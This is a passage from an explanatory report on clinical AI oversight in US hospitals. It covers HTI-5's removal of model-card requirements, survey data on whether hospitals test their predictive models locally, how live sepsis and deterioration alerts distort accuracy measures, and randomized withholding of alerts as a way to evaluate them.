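ONC gave three reasons for removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic: clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, compliance work discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Vendors had complained about the workload and tight deadlines well before HTI-5, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, welcomed the final rule in general terms without mentioning model cards.

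HHS expects HTI-5 to save about $108 million a year indefinitely, which has a present value of $1.55 billion. That estimate covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much the model cards cost.

Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards. The California Attorney General (2026) compared them to nutrition labels and argued that they can reveal possible bias, for example by showing which patients the training data came from. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a warning that the change would end the only federal transparency requirement for clinical AI inside certified record systems, which more than 96% of US hospitals use. Other commenters said the cards were meant for the committees that buy and oversee software, so it mattered little whether doctors on the wards read them.

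ONC is probably right about doctors, since the clinicians interviewed at Johns Hopkins saw little need to know how TREWS worked. But a committee choosing a sepsis model would want to know, for instance, that the developer had trained it on billing codes.

The argument for leaving safety to the FDA is also weak, because widely used sepsis models run without its authorisation. The rule against discrimination covers a narrower problem, and a score that is equally useless for everyone could satisfy it. The rule requires hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk that a decision tool discriminates, for example by race, sex or age.

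A model card can only show how a model performed elsewhere. The second Epic Sepsis Model's accuracy differed considerably between four health systems that had each trained it on their own data, so a hospital with a complete model card would still need to run its own test.

### How many hospitals test their models

Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey answered by 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those used models from the vendor of their health record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% (about 40% of all hospitals in the survey) had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% (about 29% of all hospitals) had tested them for bias.

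Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Small independent hospitals therefore depend most on the vendor's information and will have the least bargaining power to demand it once the federal requirement ends.

A later ONC brief reports more testing. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models, and of those hospitals, 82% said they evaluated the models for accuracy and 74% for bias. Some of the increase may come from differences in how the two analyses counted evaluation. The figures are also self-reported, and a hospital could answer "yes" whether it ran a model for a year without showing clinicians the scores or only reviewed a few dozen charts.

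Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 source attributes into their purchase contracts, ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model, and keep a record of the alerts staff override. The first two suggestions could replace much of what HTI-5 removes. Override records are less useful for testing accuracy, because clinicians sometimes dismiss correct alerts, as they did at Johns Hopkins.

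### Why a live model is hard to score

A hospital that tests its model after launch has another problem, because the alerts change the outcomes used to judge the model. Suppose a deterioration score flags 100 patients in a silent run. Thirty of them deteriorate, as do 20 patients the score did not flag, so the PPV is 30% and the sensitivity is 60%. The hospital then turns the alerts on, and in a similar group of patients staff prevent half of the 30 expected deteriorations. Only 15 flagged patients now deteriorate, so the PPV falls to 15% and the sensitivity to 43% (15 of 35). The model is as good as before and 15 patients are better off, but an evaluator who looked only at these figures might recommend switching it off.

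Sepsis alerts can produce the opposite error. Our 70-year-old surgical patient, for example, might have no infection but be dehydrated, with kidney results that have worsened enough to add two points to her organ failure score. An alert appears, and to be safe her doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics. With those orders she meets the Sepsis-3 definition, so the evaluator counts the alert as correct. Without the alert, she would have counted as a patient without sepsis.

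The table shows both errors in hypothetical groups of 100 flagged patients. In the sepsis example, 15 flagged patients and 10 unflagged patients would meet the definition if there were no alerts. The alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 10 more flagged patients, none of whom has an infection.

| | Silent | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration score: PPV | 30% | 15% |
| Deterioration score: sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
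| Sepsis score: PPV | 15% | 25% |
| Sepsis score: sensitivity | 60% | 71% |

Both errors can affect the same model. Early antibiotics may stop a real infection before it damages any organs, which removes a true case from the count, while unnecessary antibiotics add a false one. A PPV that stays the same for years could therefore hide large changes in either direction.

Retraining on live data can damage the model. If patients with a fast pulse and low blood pressure set off alerts and get help in time, the new data will show that such patients usually do well. A model retrained on that data may give the next such patient a low score, so that no alert appears and no one comes to help.

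### Withholding some of the alerts

A silent run avoids these problems, but its results go out of date as patients, treatments and charting habits change. A hospital also cannot easily repeat the silent run when it replaces a model. If the old model's alerts stay on while the new one runs silently, staff are already responding to many of the same patients.

Another solution is to compute every patient's score but permanently hide the alerts for a small, randomly chosen group, say 10% of patients. Outcomes in that group show how accurate the model is without the effect of its alerts. Comparing outcomes for patients whose alerts were hidden with outcomes for patients whose alerts staff saw shows whether the alerts help. MetroHealth's sepsis trial did something similar with about half of its patients.

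Checking whether alerts are still correct takes far fewer patients than finding out whether they save lives. A hospital that flags nine new patients a day would withhold about 330 alerts a year, a tenth of the total. If 16% of those were correct, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 20%, which is precise enough to detect a serious decline. But suppose 20% of flagged patients die without an alert and 18% with one. After a year, the margin of error on that two-point difference would be about 4.5 points, so the hospital could not tell whether its alerts saved lives. It would have to continue for many years or pool its data with other hospitals.

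Staff may object to hiding a warning about a patient in danger, especially when the score is very high. A hospital could therefore withhold alerts only for patients just above the threshold, but it would then learn nothing about how alerts affect the sickest patients. It must also randomize by patient rather than by alert, because otherwise a patient whose 9:00 alert was hidden might set off a visible one at 9:15.

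A hospital that is unwilling to withhold alerts can still monitor patients who score just below the threshold. If staff cannot see these patients' scores, the alerts have had little effect on their care. A change from one year to the next in how many of them deteriorate therefore suggests that a given score no longer means the same risk. Staff can also track the share of patients the model flags and the share of inputs that are missing, without waiting for outcomes. For example, the surge in sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020 justified an investigation before anyone had counted sepsis cases.
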